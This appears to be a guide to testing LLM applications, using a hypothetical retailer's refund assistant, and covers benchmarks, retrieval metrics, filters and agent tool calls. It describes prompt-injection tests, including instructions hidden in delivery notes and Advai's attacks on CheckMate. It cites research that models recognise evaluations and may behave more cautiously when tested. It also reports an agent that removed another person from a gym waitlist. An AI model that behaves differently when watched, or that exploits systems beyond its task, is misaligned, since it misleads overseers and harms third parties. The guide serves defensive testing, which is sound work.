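Moonshot groups its tests into "cookbooks", each covering one risk. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that the tester selects the API of the application or model, enters an access key, picks a cookbook and chooses how many prompts to run. Some cookbooks also need a key for the model that judges the replies. Moonshot returns a grade from A to E and a file containing every prompt, reply and verdict. The Foundation advises users to decide for themselves what result is acceptable, and the file is more useful for that than the grade.

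Either the kit or Moonshot's documentation is out of date. The kit lists CyberSecEval 4 as available in Moonshot, while the documentation describes version 3, with 251 prompts, and lists BIPIA as coming soon. Testers should record the version that ran.

Running a benchmark on an application takes more preparation than running it on a bare model. Each prompt should start a new conversation, or the assistant may refuse it because earlier prompts were abusive. The tester should use a test account and a copy of the payment system, and should record whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped each blocked request. If a filter returns an error code when it blocks a message, a grader that expects a written reply may count the block as a failure.

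Some benchmarks need changes before they can run on an application. CyberSecEval's prompt-injection test alters the system prompt, which suits a base model but would replace the instructions the retailer wants to test. The retailer can still use the test's attack templates. BIPIA's hidden instruction has to arrive by the route an attacker would use, so the retailer should put it in a delivery note. Pasting it into the chat would test a direct injection instead.

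A team that has not yet built its application could run a cheaper test based on GovTech's benchmark. GovTech sends some prompts through a system prompt like the one an application would have, such as instructions for writing job descriptions. The retailer could do the same with its draft system prompt and three candidate base models. It would learn more from this than from the suppliers' scores, though less than from testing the finished product.

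### What a high score may hide

#### Weak construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Just over half of the papers gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

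The review shows that a benchmark can be flawed even when every question in it is good. If the questions come from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, they will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and the score won't predict how a model handles larger numbers. The retailer would make the same mistake if it took all its questions from its own help page, where they are worded as if every customer knows the name of the policy.

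The percentages are approximate. Only 46 of the papers were reviewed by two people, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it can miss benchmarks from industry bodies. But the problems it describes are easy to look for in any benchmark.

Scores from enough models on several benchmarks can also help check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria. Scores on benchmarks of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). A single developer has too few systems to calculate these relationships, but can look at public results. If a "safety" benchmark ranks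 models in almost the same order as a general-knowledge test, it may mostly be measuring general capability.

#### Contamination

A score is also too high if the base model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, on which contamination has probably raised scores over time. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. Even if nobody trains on the questions, developers who keep choosing methods that raise their scores on a popular benchmark will gradually fit their models to it.

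On a safety benchmark, a contaminated model might refuse a request in its published wording but answer it when it is reworded. Some publishers therefore keep their prompts private. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, does this for all its benchmarks. This protects the score from contamination, but the retailer can't read the prompts to see whether they fit its application.

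The retailer can rewrite 50 prompts from a public benchmark, keeping the harm and directness of each the same. Suppose the assistant fails one of the originals and eight of the rewritten versions. The cause might be contamination, or the new versions might just be harder, but either way the retailer should not rely on the original score.

#### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system does so well on it that the results no longer distinguish between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page marks that benchmark as saturated, although the Starter Kit still suggests it as a reference for designing attacks. A saturated benchmark is still worth running after an update if it takes only a few minutes. A pass means little, but if the assistant fails prompts that most models handle, something has probably broken.

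Grades that compare systems can mislead in a similar way. GovTech tests whether models report that an answer is missing from their documents, and a score of 61% is enough for the top third. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system. The retailer needs to know how often its assistant fails and can't learn that from either grade.

#### Models that recognise a test

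A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at distinguishing the two, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92. Current models are much stronger and may well do better.

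A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but if it is more careful when it suspects one, its score will make it look safer than it is with customers. Published safety prompts on subjects such as nerve gas are easy to recognise as tests in a household-goods retailer's chat window, because few customers would ask about them there. A harmful request is harder to recognise as a test if it comes up in a conversation about a realistic order.

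#### Refusals that are only about scope

A narrow application can do badly on XSTest's safe prompts just because it only answers questions on its subject. The same restriction can inflate its safety score, because XSTest also contains 200 unsafe prompts, and the retailer's assistant may decline all of them with "I can only help with orders and products". Those refusals are safe and show that the restriction works, but they don't show what the assistant would do if a customer raised the same harm while asking about kitchen knives, which the restriction allows. To test that, the retailer has to put the harmful requests into conversations about its products.

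### Benchmarks with more than one turn

Some benchmarks include multi-turn conversations, although IMDA says that benchmarks cater only to single-turn interactions (one message and one reply) and mostly leaves longer conversations to red teaming. IMDA's description does fit MLCommons' jailbreak draft. By early December 2026, however, Gray Swan had tested 54 models on two benchmarks of chemical and biological misuse, each with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Attacks on the chemical benchmark broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time.

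There are two ways to build a multi-turn benchmark. The simpler one is to write every user message in advance. The retailer could script a customer who asks for a $45 refund, gives the order number and then claims that the kettle cost $145. This works as long as the assistant replies roughly as expected. If it asks for a photograph after the first message, the customer will still reply with the order number, and the rest of the conversation will be unrealistic.

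The other way is to fix the customer's situation and goal and have a second model write the customer's messages, as many agent benchmarks do. The conversation then makes sense whatever the assistant says, but it differs each time, so each case has to be run several times.

IMDA's advice still holds in a weaker form. A benchmark can test conversations that somebody thought of in advance, but a person is better at noticing an odd reply and pursuing it. An application that customers will talk to at length needs both kinds of test. For instance, Changi Airport's chatbot holds multi-turn conversations, and its testers used simulated users as well as automated red teaming, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

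### CheckMate: 400 public prompts and 386 written for the product

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages users forward to it on WhatsApp. An agent searches the web, visits pages or scans links, then writes a short verdict. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how the testing firm Advai used public benchmarks for a first look and then wrote its own prompts.

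Advai began with 300 prompts from PINT, 100 from BIPIA and 50 of its own. It ran them through CheckMate's programming interface and gave every test an ID that recorded the type of input, the attacker's objective, the experiment, the run, the prompt and the repeat. The IDs made it easy to group the results by objective.

Advai's experts then wrote 386 prompts specifically for CheckMate. Some were scam messages, changed slightly to try to make the service call them genuine. Finally, Advai used language models to generate 380 more prompts based on the human-written ones, and ran 1,112 queries to estimate how often each kind of failure occurred.

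Advai concluded that the public benchmarks were useful at first but not a strong indicator of overall robustness, because CheckMate's system prompt and review steps had changed the model's behaviour too much. The public prompts also did not have to fool a person, whereas a real scam message has to fool both CheckMate and the person who received it. A text full of strange commands is therefore no use to a scammer, even if the model obeys it.

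The case would be stronger evidence if it included failure rates for each set of prompts, because readers can't tell how much the benchmarks missed without them. CheckMate also resisted many of the attacks. Advai attributes this to the product's design, including its single-turn format and limited inputs and outputs.

Advai used only the prompt injections from PINT and left out the harmless look-alikes. The look-alikes would have been especially useful here because CheckMate's users routinely forward suspicious text, and the service can't help them if it rejects that text.

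Advai spent 6 hours connecting to CheckMate, 115 hours on human evaluation and 16 hours on the system for generating prompts. Most of the human evaluation time probably went into writing the 386 prompts and reviewing the replies. That is a lot of work for a small team, so it makes sense to run the public prompts first and fix any problems they reveal.

### Adopt, adapt or reject

A team can decide what to do with a benchmark in an hour or two:

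1. Match the benchmark to a row of the risk table, and drop it if there is no such row.
2. Read about 30 prompts with their labels. Mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for. The Starter Kit itself gives a harmless XSTest prompt, the one about making one's wife explode with laughter, as an example of an unsafe one.
3. Check the language, the form of interaction, the grader and the version, and whether the benchmark is saturated.
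4. Run the 30 prompts through the application and read the replies, keeping scope refusals and filter blocks separate from the rest.
5. Adopt the benchmark if users could plausibly send most of the prompts. Adapt it if the harm or the attack is relevant but the setting is wrong. Reject it if rewriting the prompts would take as long as starting from nothing.
6. Before the full run, fix the version, the judge and the pass mark.

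Adapting a benchmark often means keeping the attack technique and replacing its goal. Fourtitude, which builds customer-service chatbots for Southeast Asia, supplied 68 questions on culture, race, religion and general safety, the subjects its clients worry about. The testing firm AIDX turned these into 680 adversarial prompts and, as IMDA reports, combined them with ten known general-purpose attack techniques.

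The retailer, which sells only in English and not in Singapore, might decide as follows.

| Benchmark | Decision | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety, public set | Adopt, and adapt a sample | Run all 1,200 prompts unchanged, then move five from each relevant category into conversations about products |
| AILuminate jailbreak | Wait | Look again when MLCommons releases version 1.0 |
| PINT | Adopt | Test the input filter alone, including the harmless look-alikes |
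| CyberSecEval | Adapt | Keep the attack templates and the retailer's own system prompt; make the goal a refund above $100 |
| BIPIA | Adapt | Put the hidden instructions in delivery notes, with the same goal |
| XSTest | Reject | Use the retailer's own legitimate requests |
| MMLU | Reject | Use questions about the returns policy |
| RabakBench and SGHateCheck | Reject | Reconsider if the shop starts selling in Singapore |

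A perfect score on AILuminate would not be enough for the hard gate on illegal content. With 100 prompts in a category, a model that fails none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 3% on prompts of that kind. The retailer should also report results on the rewritten prompts separately, because only results on the unchanged prompts can be compared with the base model's results on the same set.

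## Testing retrieval, system prompts and filters

Output tests and benchmarks show how often the retailer's assistant fails, but they rarely show which part to repair. Component tests narrow down the possible causes. A wrong answer about a guarantee, for example, could come from the search, the model, an instruction in the system prompt or a filter that deleted half the question.

### Two ways to test a part

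A tester can run one part on its own, or run the whole application on the same cases with and without that part. IMDA compares the first method to a unit test and the second to an ablation test.

Testing a part in isolation takes less work and shows clearly whether the part does its own job, but not how much that job matters to the application. For example, a filter might miss a fifth of abusive messages while the model answers all of those politely. An ablation test removes the part and measures the effect on the whole application. The result can mislead when two parts do the same work, because removing either one may change little while the other remains.

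| Input filter | Instruction against abuse in the system prompt | Abusive replies |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 of 200 |
| Off | On | 4 of 200 |
| On | Off | 5 of 200 |
| Off | Off | 60 of 200 |

A team that switched off one part at a time would conclude that neither part has much effect. Two parts have only four on/off combinations, so the retailer can test them all. Six parts have 64, so it makes sense to test combinations only of parts meant to stop the same failure.

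Both methods need a log of what passed between the parts. For each request, the log should contain:

- the customer's message before and after the input filter
- the query sent to the search, and the text, source and rank of each passage it returned
- the full text the model received, and any tool calls it made
- the reply before and after the output filter, with each filter's score
- the account that made the request, and the versions of the documents, system prompt and base model.

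*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial retrieval services, used such logs to assign each failure to one of three causes: the answer was missing from the retrieved text, the model was given the answer but didn't use it, or the grader was wrong. It could examine the retrieved text only where the supplier's interface returned it. A company that buys retrieval from a supplier should check that the interface does this before signing the contract.

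### Precision and recall of passages

Suppose the assistant needs two passages to answer the kettle question: the guarantee on electrical goods and the rule that refunds go back to the customer's card. The search returns four passages: the guarantee on electrical goods, the 30-day rule for unwanted goods, the guarantee on furniture and a page about descaling kettles.

precision = correct passages retrieved ÷ all passages retrieved = 1 ÷ 4 = 25%

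recall = correct passages retrieved ÷ all correct passages = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

Precision and recall both depend on how many passages the search returns. If only one passage holds the answer and the search always returns five, precision can't exceed 20%. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) points out that recall rises mechanically as the search returns more passages. If the retailer's policies fill 60 passages and the search returns 30 of them, picking at random would give a recall of 50% on average. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of passages returned and the size of the document store.

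#### Finding the correct passages

To calculate recall, the tester needs a list of the correct passages for each question. If a language model wrote the question from a passage, that passage goes on the list. IMDA warns that this method is unreliable when documents overlap. For example, if a question about a guarantee was written from one document and the search returns a product page that states the same guarantee, a simple check will count a good result as a miss.

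For real customer questions, staff have to find the relevant passages themselves. They can save time by running two or three different search methods and judging only the combined top results, but they will miss any passage that none of the methods found. The list of relevant passages should record the sentence that holds the answer as well as the passage's number, because the numbers change whenever somebody splits the documents differently.

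Without a list of the relevant passages, a model judge can still rate each returned passage for relevance. That gives precision but not recall, since nobody knows which relevant passages the search missed. The judge also needs to be told whether a relevant passage must help answer the question or only be on the same topic. The furniture guarantee meets only the second definition.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes labelling the passages as a set. The context is sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. Someone can apply this label without knowing the right answer, and it doesn't penalise the search for finding the guarantee on a different page. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, matched the human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched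 them in 81%. With so few cases, the 95% interval around 93% runs from about 87% to 96%.

A sufficient context can still be wrong. Last year's guarantee page supports a plausible answer to the kettle question, and if somebody left that page in the document store, the error comes from the outdated page rather than from the search or the model.

### The grounding score

The grounding score, also called faithfulness, is the share of claims in a reply supported by the material the model received. The tester splits the reply into claims, as in an accuracy test, and compares each one with that material. Suppose that for the five-claim reply about the kettle, the model had received the guarantee, the 30-day rule, the order record and a confirmation of the $45 payment.

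| Claim in the assistant's reply | Accurate? | Supported by the material? |
|---|---|---|
| The one-year guarantee covers the kettle | Yes | Yes |
| The shop has refunded $45 | Yes | Yes |
| The money will arrive within two working days | No | No |
| Customers may return unwanted goods within 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Orders above $50 ship free | Yes | No |

grounding score = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

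The reply's precision was 80%, because the claim about free shipping happens to be true. The model either guessed it or learned it in training, and will probably keep repeating it after the shop changes its delivery charges. A reply can also be fully grounded but wrong, for example when it is based on last year's guarantee, so a grounding test can't replace an accuracy test.

The material given to the judge has to include the records that the retailer's software returned. If it includes only the policy passages, the judge will mark the $45 refund as unsupported.

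The tester should also report completeness, because a reply that copies an irrelevant passage word for word scores 100%, and a refusal has no claims to score. Completeness matters most when the passages cover only part of a question, which is the subject of *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). If a customer asks whether the guarantee covers the kettle and whether the shop will collect it, and the passages don't mention collection, the assistant should answer the part about the guarantee and decline the part about collection. A single score for the whole reply wouldn't show which part went wrong.

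Several ready-made tools measure grounding. DeepEval, an open-source toolkit, uses one language model to extract the claims and then check them. Amazon's service returns a score that rises with grounding, while Microsoft's returns the share of the text that is ungrounded.

### Diagnosing 200 answers

Suppose the retailer tests the assistant on 200 policy questions and it answers 170 (85%) correctly, far below the 98% pass mark. Staff then check the log to see whether the search returned the right passage for each question.

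| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage retrieved | 155 | 12 | 167 | 93% |
| Right passage missing | 15 | 18 | 33 | 45% |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 | 85% |

In 18 cases the search didn't return the passage needed and the answer was wrong. Staff should first check whether the document store contains the passage. If it doesn't, somebody has to write it. If it does, the team needs to improve the search, for example by splitting the documents differently, combining keyword search with search by meaning, or returning more passages. The assistant should also have said that it didn't know, so these cases point to a weakness in its instructions too.

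In 12 cases the model had the right passage and still failed to answer correctly, so a better search won't fix these. After ruling out grading errors, the team should separate wrong answers from refusals. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals even though the answer was in the retrieved text. If the retailer finds similar refusals, it should loosen the system prompt. If the model misread the rule, the remedy may be a clearer document, fewer competing passages or a stronger model.

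Output tests miss the fault in the 15 cases where the assistant answered correctly without the right passage. Joren and colleagues found that leading 2024 models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, some passages gave a useful hint, and sometimes the model knew the answer from training. Some "insufficient" labels were also wrong. The retailer can test these cases by changing the rule in a copy of the documents, for example from 30 days to 21. If the assistant still answers 30, it isn't using the document, and the search needs the same repair as in the 18 failures.

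The remaining 155 need no repair, although a few may also be correct for the wrong reason. A grounding check on a sample would help find them.

#### Checking the cause

The gap between 93% and 45% is too large to be chance, because even with only 33 cases, the interval around 45% runs from about 30% to 62%. But the search may fail mostly on vague or unusual questions that would be hard for the model even with the right passage.

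An ablation test can settle this. The team adds the right passage to the model's input by hand for all 33 questions and runs them again. If about 31 answers are now correct, the search was the problem, and repairing it would raise overall accuracy to about 93%. If only 22 are correct, many of the questions were hard even with the right passage. Repairing all 12 model errors but not the search would give 182 correct answers, or 91%, so the retailer needs both repairs to reach 98%.

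The team can also delete the passages the assistant needs and see what it does, much as Foo and colleagues removed single facts. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this with 400 questions from each of three datasets and counted refusals, unsupported wrong answers and correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, an agent with a standard hybrid search and no access to the evidence refused 66% of the questions, answered 16% wrongly and answered 18% correctly. A tester who counted only wrong answers would miss the correct ones, which correspond to the retailer's 15.

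### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test that started with the whole application and then moved to its parts. The application was the assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website, which answers travel questions from the airline's own documents, using both keyword search and search by meaning. The airline and its testers considered inaccurate or incomplete answers the main remaining risk, because misinforming users about travel requirements could cost the airline money or damage its reputation.

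The test used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of questions from the airline's internal tests. Resaro introduced misspellings and synonyms to imitate ordinary users, and ran every measurement on both normal and altered questions.

The first stage looked only at the final answers. A language model split each answer and its reference into claims, and a judge calculated precision and recall. Resaro then combined these in an F1 score:

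F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer that leaves things out can have the same F1 as one that makes things up. F1 is 87% both for 95% precision with 80% recall and for 80% precision with 95% recall. The second stage therefore measured grounding, retrieval precision and retrieval recall separately. If retrieval recall drops on misspelt questions while grounding stays the same, the search has trouble with the spelling and the model is working normally.

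Resaro published the method but not the scores, so the case doesn't show how many faults the second stage found that the first had missed. The measurements also show where a fault is but don't prove what caused it, because nobody ran the assistant with a part removed. The airline's layered prompt was an obvious part to test this way. It puts safety instructions both before and after the user's question, and removing the second set would show whether it makes any difference.

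Each question ran once, and every claim counted equally. Resaro lists repeated runs and weighting the important claims as improvements for later tests.

### More passages or fewer

IMDA advises developers to favour recall at first, because models tend to be good at separating relevant from irrelevant information. It adds that if recall is high but the answers are still poor, the model may be receiving too much information. Research on distracting passages only partly supports this advice.

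Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer. They define the passage's distracting effect as

1 − probability that the model abstains.

Given only the right passage, Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered this to 80.1%, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it to 75.2%. Across seven open models, adding a strongly distracting passage lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

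The irrelevant passages that ranked highest in the search distracted the LLM most. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A better search returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return are more distracting.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied much longer inputs of 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) and found that the first few look-alike passages do a disproportionate share of the damage. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, raising their share of the irrelevant text from 0% to 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy. The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a look-alike token competed for attention about 340 times as strongly as a token of meaningless filler. If look-alikes make up a share *p*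 of the irrelevant text, their share of the competition is

340*p* ÷ (340*p* + 1 − *p*),

which is already 97% when *p* is 10%. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend putting precision ahead of recall. That is reasonable for an application that reads about a thousand passages at once, but the retailer's assistant reads five.

#### Newer models

Results for more recent models vary widely. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a misleading passage for each question. With these passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MultihopRAG, which requires combining documents, fell from 84 to 33. A random document lowered it only to 81. On another retrieval test, the misleading passages lowered the same model's score by less than two points.

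In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used real documents instead. They asked 270 questions about long reports and manuals, and added documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer.

| Model | Right document alone | With four look-alikes | With four random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

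A loss of one to six points is much closer to what IMDA assumes. The difference probably depends on whether the extra passage merely lacks the answer or gives a wrong one. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise found that passages giving a plausible wrong answer were harder to filter out than passages belonging to other questions. The retailer should worry more about last year's returns policy than about its descaling page, and should delete old versions from the store.

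#### What a missing passage costs

Retrieving too few passages can be worse, because models often answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 small and medium-sized models that were instructed to reply "unanswerable" to questions whose answers weren't in the documents. They still answered between 40% and 99% of those questions, and some also refused up to 30% of the questions they could have answered.

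In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a similar instruction worked well on three small models when the answer was missing, with the models answering at most 3% of the questions. When a fluent passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 14% and 74%. Larger models may do better, but the retailer should test both situations separately.

The table of 200 answers lets the retailer compare the two costs. Suppose that returning ten passages instead of five would raise recall from 83.5% to 90%. If nothing else changed, accuracy would rise by

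(90% − 83.5%) × (93% − 45%) ≈ 3 percentage points.

But the extra passages may confuse the model on the 90% of questions where it already has the right one. If they lower its accuracy on those questions by more than about 3.4 points, the assistant gets worse overall. The losses that Amiraz and colleagues measured would exceed that threshold, while those in Luo and colleagues' tests could be above or below it.

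So the retailer has to try several settings. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a test on public-health questions, most models did best with three or five passages. Five passages included the right one at least 95% of the time, and ten mostly added noise.

A common compromise is to search broadly and then rerank the results, as *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) does. The evidence seems to support favouring recall in the first search and precision in what reaches the model, but the retailer should run its questions with and without the reranker to check that it helps.

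### Access control and leaks through retrieval

According to IMDA, retrieval can leak data in two ways. The search may access documents that the user has no right to see, or it may fetch sensitive details that the user is allowed to see but that aren't needed to answer the question.

To test access control in retrieval, the retailer lists its types of user and groups of documents and decides who may read what. Customers may read the public policies and their own orders. Support staff may also read the manual on spotting refund fraud. The tester marks a few records in each group as confidential, signs in as each type of user and asks questions that closely match those records.

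The tester should check the retrieved passages in the log as well as the replies. If the system retrieves the fraud manual for a customer's question, the test has failed even if the reply never mentions the manual, because nothing prevented the model from including it. The tester can also search the log for the planted address from the leakage tests.

The tests should also include questions whose answers each type of user is allowed to read, because filtering can make these answers worse. Some systems search all documents first and then remove forbidden passages. If three of the top five results are removed, the model has only two passages to answer from, and accuracy drops for no visible reason. The tester should also withdraw a user's permission and repeat the question, because a search index may keep the old permissions until somebody rebuilds it.

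To check whether the application reveals unnecessary details, a tester can add a note about a customer's illness to a test order and ask when the order will arrive. The note shouldn't appear in the reply, and ideally it shouldn't reach the model either. Removing such notes before indexing is safer than telling the model to ignore them. Red teaming covers the separate problem of an attacker who can edit a document.

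### System prompts

A system prompt can't run alone, so IMDA recommends testing the model with and without it on the cases from the output tests. But deleting the whole prompt also deletes the description of the assistant's job, so the retailer will learn more by removing or changing one instruction at a time.

Suppose a team tests a new instruction never to reveal personal data. The team sends the model 200 requests for other customers' details and 200 legitimate requests. It runs the model on invented records, without the software restrictions that would normally block a leak.

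| Instruction | Leaks in 200 improper requests | Refusals in 200 legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |
| Never reveal personal data | 6 (3%) | 14 (7%) |
| Never reveal another customer's data; signed-in customers may see their own | 6 (3%) | 4 (2%) |

The first wording prevents most leaks but pushes over-refusal above the 2% limit, because the assistant refuses to tell customers their own delivery address. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this kind of general shift towards caution. The more specific wording solves the problem. If leaks had hardly fallen, the retailer could have listed the types of data that still got out or added examples of good replies. If leaks had risen, it would have needed to rewrite the instruction.

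Even the better wording lets 3% through, so it can't meet a hard gate by itself. IMDA notes that security bodies advise against relying on system prompts as critical controls. The retailer still needs the order software to enforce the rule.

#### Side effects of edits

An edit to the system prompt that fixes one failure can cause another. For example, IMDA suggests warning the model about encoded instructions that may hide harmful intent. That might help against some attacks, but the assistant could also mistake a product code such as KT-45/B2 for an encoded instruction. The team should rerun the full test set after each edit, including the legitimate requests, and look at the cases that changed from pass to fail. Changing several instructions at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a change in the results.

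The same applies to advice about grounding. IMDA suggests telling the model to rely only on the information provided, or to reason step by step. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, explicit instructions to abstain helped small models, but step-by-step reasoning added little. A team that adds both should check whether step-by-step reasoning improves answers enough to justify the longer wait.

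### Filters

A filter can fail by letting through something it should block or by blocking something harmless. In either case, the tester needs the filter's score as well as its decision to tell whether the problem is the threshold or the filter itself.

Suppose the retailer's input filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score 0.7 or more. If a threatening message scores 0.65, the filter detected the threat but the threshold is too high. If it scores 0.05, the filter missed the threat, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would block almost every message. The retailer would instead need a second filter, a new rule or better training examples.

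Rule-based filters have no score to examine, so the tester has to look at the rules. Some rules catch deliberate misspellings by matching words a few letters away from a banned one. "Mill" is one letter away from "kill", so a household-goods shop that uses such a rule may block every question about pepper mills.

#### Choosing a threshold

IMDA starts its diagnosis with the failures from the output tests. This works for finding causes but not for setting the filter's threshold, because a new threshold also changes the result for messages the filter currently handles correctly. To set the threshold, the retailer should score a full set of messages, say 200 harmful and 1,000 legitimate.

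| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| 0.7 | 170 of 200 (85%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| 0.5 | 184 of 200 (92%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| 0.3 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

At the current threshold of 0.7, the filter misses 30 harmful messages. Ten of them score below 0.3, which means the filter failed to recognize them as harmful. Lowering the threshold could in principle catch the other 20.

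Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch another 7% of harmful messages and block another 2.2% of legitimate ones, but customers send far more legitimate messages. If the shop receives 20,000 messages a month and 100 are harmful, the lower threshold stops 7 more harmful messages and blocks about 438 more legitimate ones, or roughly 63 for each harmful one. That might be worth it for threats of violence, but it isn't for mild swearing. The lower threshold would also put the filter alone above the retailer's 2% limit on over-refusal.

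If the filter scores categories separately, the retailer could keep the 0.7 threshold for most messages and use a lower one for the most serious category. The retailer should then check the thresholds on messages it didn't use to choose them.

#### Realistic inputs

Input and output filters need different test cases. The input filter has to recognise a customer's request for someone's address, while the output filter has to recognise the address in a friendly reply. To test the output filter, the retailer can take replies from its logs and insert invented addresses, phone numbers and card numbers.

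Some filters mask data instead of blocking the whole message, and the tester should check what is left. If the input filter mistakes a 16-digit order number for a card number and masks it, the assistant can't find the order. It will keep asking for a number the customer has already given, and the team may blame the model unless the log contains the message from before and after filtering.

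## Testing tool calls and multi-step agents

The retailer's assistant can handle the request about the broken kettle badly and still send the customer a perfect reply: "We have refunded $45 to your card." It may have issued the refund twice, or refunded a different order that also cost $45. It may have skipped checking the guarantee and issued a refund that happened to be due, or opened another customer's record during the process. A grader who reads only the reply would pass all of these runs.

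Chee reports that an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waitlist. A test that checked only for a confirmed booking would have missed this harm.

### Checks for one refund

The table lists what the retailer could check when testing the kettle request. The test account has one order for a faulty $45 kettle, which is still under guarantee, and a few other orders.

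| Question | Pass | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant need a tool? | It looks up the order before deciding | Log of tool calls |
| Did it choose the right tool? | It uses the refund tool, not the one that issues store credit | Log of tool calls |
| Were the arguments right? | The request names the kettle's order and $45 | Log of tool calls |
| Did it stay within its permissions? | It opens only this customer's records | Log of the order software |
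| Did it handle errors? | If the payment service times out, it finds out whether the refund went through before trying again | A second run with a simulated time-out |
| Is the resulting state right? | The database shows one new refund of $45 to the original card, and no other order has changed | Database before and after |
| Did it stop? | It makes no further calls once the payment service confirms the refund | Log of tool calls |
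| Is the reply true? | The amount and card in the reply match the payment record | Reply and database |

The first check needs some cases where the model should call no tools. A customer who asks how long the guarantee on kettles lasts doesn't need an order lookup, which would take time and give the model personal data it doesn't need.

Ordinary code can check the arguments of a tool call, and it should check the units too. If the refund tool expects cents and the model sends 45 for a $45 refund, the customer gets 45 cents. A clearer tool description may fix this, since the description is the model's only information about the tool.

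An assistant that tries again after a time-out may pay twice, because the first payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. The payment software can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference and rejecting a second request with the same one. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, also lists malformed tool output as a risk. The retailer could test for this with an order record that has no price.

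An agent can repeat the same calls until something stops it. A cap of, say, ten calls per request limits the damage, and the tester should count any run that reaches the cap as a failure. An agent can also stop too soon, for example by writing "I'll refund that now" and ending its turn without issuing the refund.

### Judging the end state or the path

A tester can grade the agent's path (the sequence of steps it took) or grade the end state by comparing the database after the run with the one a correct run would leave.

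End-state grading is usually the better starting point. Any valid route passes, and code can do the comparison if it ignores details that change from run to run, such as the time of the refund. But the comparison can't detect that the assistant opened another customer's order, because reading a record doesn't change the order or payment data. It also can't distinguish a justified refund from one that was correct only by luck. If the correct result is no change, as when somebody demands a $150 refund, an agent that does nothing will pass. The retailer needs to read the replies in those cases and also include matching requests that should lead to a payment.

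Path grading can detect forbidden steps, but a fixed expected path will fail some agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose the assistant has to read the order, the guarantee and the list of earlier refunds before it pays. It can do these lookups in any of six orders, all of them fine, but a test that expects one order will reject the other five. The test will also fail an assistant that first lists the customer's recent purchases because the customer forgot to give an order number.

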